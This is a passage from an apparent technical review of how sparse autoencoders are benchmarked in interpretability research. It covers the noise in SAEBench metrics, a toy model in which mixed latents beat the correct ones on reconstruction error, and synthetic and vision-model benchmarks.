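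### Which metrics can tell autoencoders apart?

A small gain on a benchmark means little if the same autoencoder gets a different score when the evaluation is rerun. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested SAEBench's metrics by running each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder, tracking scores during training, and comparing scores with the ground truth on synthetic data.

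Chanin repeated the tests of latent quality, but not the reconstruction metrics, on a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 latents. He changed only the random seed between runs, so any spread in the scores was noise. Using five runs to estimate that noise, he calculated that two autoencoders with one run each must score at least 3.93 standard deviations apart before the gap is unlikely to be chance.

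For the second test, he trained two sets of four autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the first set, he deliberately varied the design (BatchTopK or Matryoshka) and K (50 or 100). He saved each autoencoder 28 times during training and divided the spread between autoencoders by the fluctuation within each run.

The second set was closer to what researchers usually compare. It had four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested groups of latents, from one to four, the code sampled at each training step. Chanin believes Google DeepMind sampled groups in the same way for the Matryoshka autoencoders in Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025. He trained each variant from three random seeds and measured how much of the variation in each score came from the choice of variant.

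| Metric | Smallest reliable gap, one run each | Spread between designs ÷ fluctuation | Share of variation due to the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | not tested | 14.2 | 39% |
| Explained variance | not tested | 14.2 | 39% |
| KL divergence | not tested | 10.4 | 12% |
| Prediction loss | not tested | 8.4 | 16% |
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.008 | 5.4 to 6.6 | 25% |
| Original probing test, one latent | 0.035 | 4.2 | 5% |
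| Removing spurious correlations, 10 latents | 0.031 | 3.5 to 3.9 | 9% |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.04 | 1.1 to 1.6 | 10% |

Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents tied to one class, such as a profession, and tests whether the model's information about other classes survives. Scores at this setting averaged 0.025, which is less than the smallest difference in scores that the metric can reliably detect.

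MSE and explained variance tied for the cleanest separation of the varied set, but these are not independent results. On the same tokens, explained variance computed as a ratio of averages is 1 − MSE/V, where V is constant, so converting one metric to the other scales the spread and the fluctuation equally. Part of the separation was also predictable, because an autoencoder with 100 latents per token should reconstruct better than one with 50.

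The second set is a harder test. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of 34 metrics, a threshold that pure noise exceeded less than once in 1,000 simulations. Chanin calls four of the seven core reconstruction metrics: MSE, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, and the share of latents that ever fire. The last of these measures how the autoencoder uses its latents, not how accurately it reconstructs. Prediction loss and KL divergence, which measure the effect on the language model, fell below the threshold, so they distinguished the variants less well than reconstruction error did.

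Ranking the four variants by MSE gave the same order with every seed, and the variant with a single nested group was best. The larger probing test with five latents also had the same winner every time, but it was the variant with two groups.

For the third test, Chanin used artificial activations made from known features. Probing scores mostly rose with the quality of the latents, but the score for removing spurious correlations did so only when the test deleted few latents. When it deleted 500, better autoencoders tended to score worse. Even with the usual 10 deleted, a perfect autoencoder ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On real activations, the spurious-correlation score and targeted probe perturbation both fell during training when many latents were deleted, as if an untrained autoencoder were better.

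Chanin advises against using either test. His advice weakens part of SAEBench's case for Matryoshka autoencoders, which clearly led in removing spurious correlations. He didn't audit feature absorption, where they also led.

Reconstruction metrics can also catch failures that probing misses. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a working Gemma Scope autoencoder, so that every latent was paired with the wrong direction. Its probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, because probing uses only the encoder. Any measure of reconstruction error would reveal the damage. He recommends reporting reconstruction, KL divergence and prediction loss by default, alongside probing.

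The audit also shows that shared code can make benchmark scores reproducible. Chanin reran the benchmark on a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and compared his scores with those the SAEBench team had published. His score for probing with one latent was 0.756, compared with the team's 0.760, and nearly all the other scores he checked were within 0.012 of the published ones. However, when he used fewer datasets to save computing time, the same autoencoder's score for removing spurious correlations dropped from 0.287 to 0.208.

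### A better score for the wrong latents

A lower MSE does not always mean better latents, so even precise MSE values are not always enough to settle a comparison. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with artificial activations generated from 50 known features at right angles to one another. An average of 11 features were active at a time, and some tended to appear together while others tended not to.

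They then compared two autoencoders with an L0 of 5, one with trained latents and one whose latents were the true features. The trained autoencoder had a lower MSE (2.73, compared with 4.88), although its latents were mixtures of several features.

A smaller example shows how mixing features can reduce reconstruction error. Suppose half of all tokens contain both feature A and feature B, with activation (1, 1), a quarter contain only A, with activation (1, 0), and a quarter contain only B, with activation (0, 1). The autoencoder may use one latent per token and has no offset. The correct latents point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the mixed ones point along (2, 1) and (1, 2).

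| Token | Share of tokens | Squared error, correct latents | Squared error, mixed latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A only | 1/4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B only | 1/4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With only one latent available, the correct autoencoder must leave out a whole feature whenever features A and B are both present. A latent that is mostly A with some B captures most of such a token but causes a small error everywhere else. Because this latent points in the wrong direction, anyone who took it to represent A and used it to strengthen A in the language model would also strengthen B.

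This comparison follows the conventions. Both autoencoders have an L0 of 1, and their errors use the same tokens, unit and formula. Explained variance, computed as a ratio of averages, agrees with the MSE, at 47% for the mixed latents and −33% for the correct ones. The numbers are exact and comparable, but they measure which autoencoder reconstructs better with one latent, while a researcher looking for the model's features wants to know which latents match them. The same autoencoder is best on both counts only when it can use enough latents per token. With an average of 1.5 latents per token, the number of features actually present, the correct autoencoder would have no error.

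In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, even a slight shortage of active latents caused an autoencoder to mix features. They started it at the correct solution for data with an average of two active features, but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active latents, and training moved it away from that solution. Allowing too many active latents also produced mixtures, though many of the latents stayed correct.

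Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the sparsity–fidelity curve is not a sound way to evaluate autoencoders, because it would lead researchers to reject a perfect autoencoder at an L0 below the true value. The toy model supports this for L0 values that are too low. It is harder to tell which published comparisons are affected, since nobody knows how many features a real activation contains. They think most autoencoders in use have too low an L0.

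One way to estimate the right L0 is to multiply activations by all the decoder directions and take a value fairly far down the ranking. If latents are clean, most should have almost nothing to do with a given activation, so this value should be small. In the toy model, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen this way also gave the best probing results. The value is in activation units, so its size can't be compared between layers, but rescaling the activations by a constant wouldn't change the L0 at which it is lowest.

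*SynthSAEBench* repeats the comparison on a larger scale, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features can appear only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, around the true value of 34. Matryoshka autoencoders had the latents closest to the true features, despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed well by exploiting chance overlaps between features, but did not learn the features themselves.

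Results on artificial data can't establish what happens in a language model. The artificial activations are sums of features by construction, which is the assumption that Heimersheim's clustering experiment tried to test. Their norms are also unusually uniform, with an average of 28 and a standard deviation of 5, so scaling to an average norm and scaling to an average squared norm would differ by only 1.6%. The benchmark therefore can't reveal the problems that a few very large activations cause in models such as Qwen. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present it as a minimum requirement, arguing that a design that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on a real model.

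### Comparing across vision models

Researchers who study image models had no standard protocol of this kind until *ViSAEBench*, by Gohil, Sheng and Feng. The team trained 60 autoencoders on five vision models of the same type and size, which processed the same images but had been trained in different ways. They scored the autoencoders on seven metrics to find out how much of the variation in scores came from the vision model and how much from the autoencoder's settings.

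The choice of vision model explained over 90% of the variation on three metrics and over 60% on five. Reconstruction error was the only metric on which the autoencoder's settings mattered more. If two papers test different autoencoder designs on different vision models, the differences in their results could therefore come mostly from the vision models.

Gohil and colleagues also report that reconstruction error and performance on later tasks diverge across the vision models, with a rank correlation of −0.70. This correlation shows a divergence only if the team reversed the error scale so that higher values mean better reconstruction. Otherwise, it means that larger errors went with worse performance, so the two metrics agree. The correlation may also rest on only five points, if the team used one average per vision model. Random orderings of five points give a correlation at least this strong,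 in either direction, about 23% of the time.
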